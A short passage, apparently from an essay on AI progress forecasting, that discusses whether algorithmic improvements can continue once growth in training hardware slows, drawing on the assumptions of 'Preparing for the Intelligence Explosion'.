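How long this can continue depends on whether software can keep improving after hardware slows down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that software and hardware progress will keep the same ratio as before. If training computation grows another 10,000-fold over a decade, algorithms improve about 1,000-fold, and effective training computation grows about fivefold a year, compared with at least tenfold in recent years. On that assumption, a shortage of electricity or chips would slow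 progress in algorithms as well as hardware. If researchers can instead find better algorithms without ever larger computers, software could keep improving even after hardware stopped growing.
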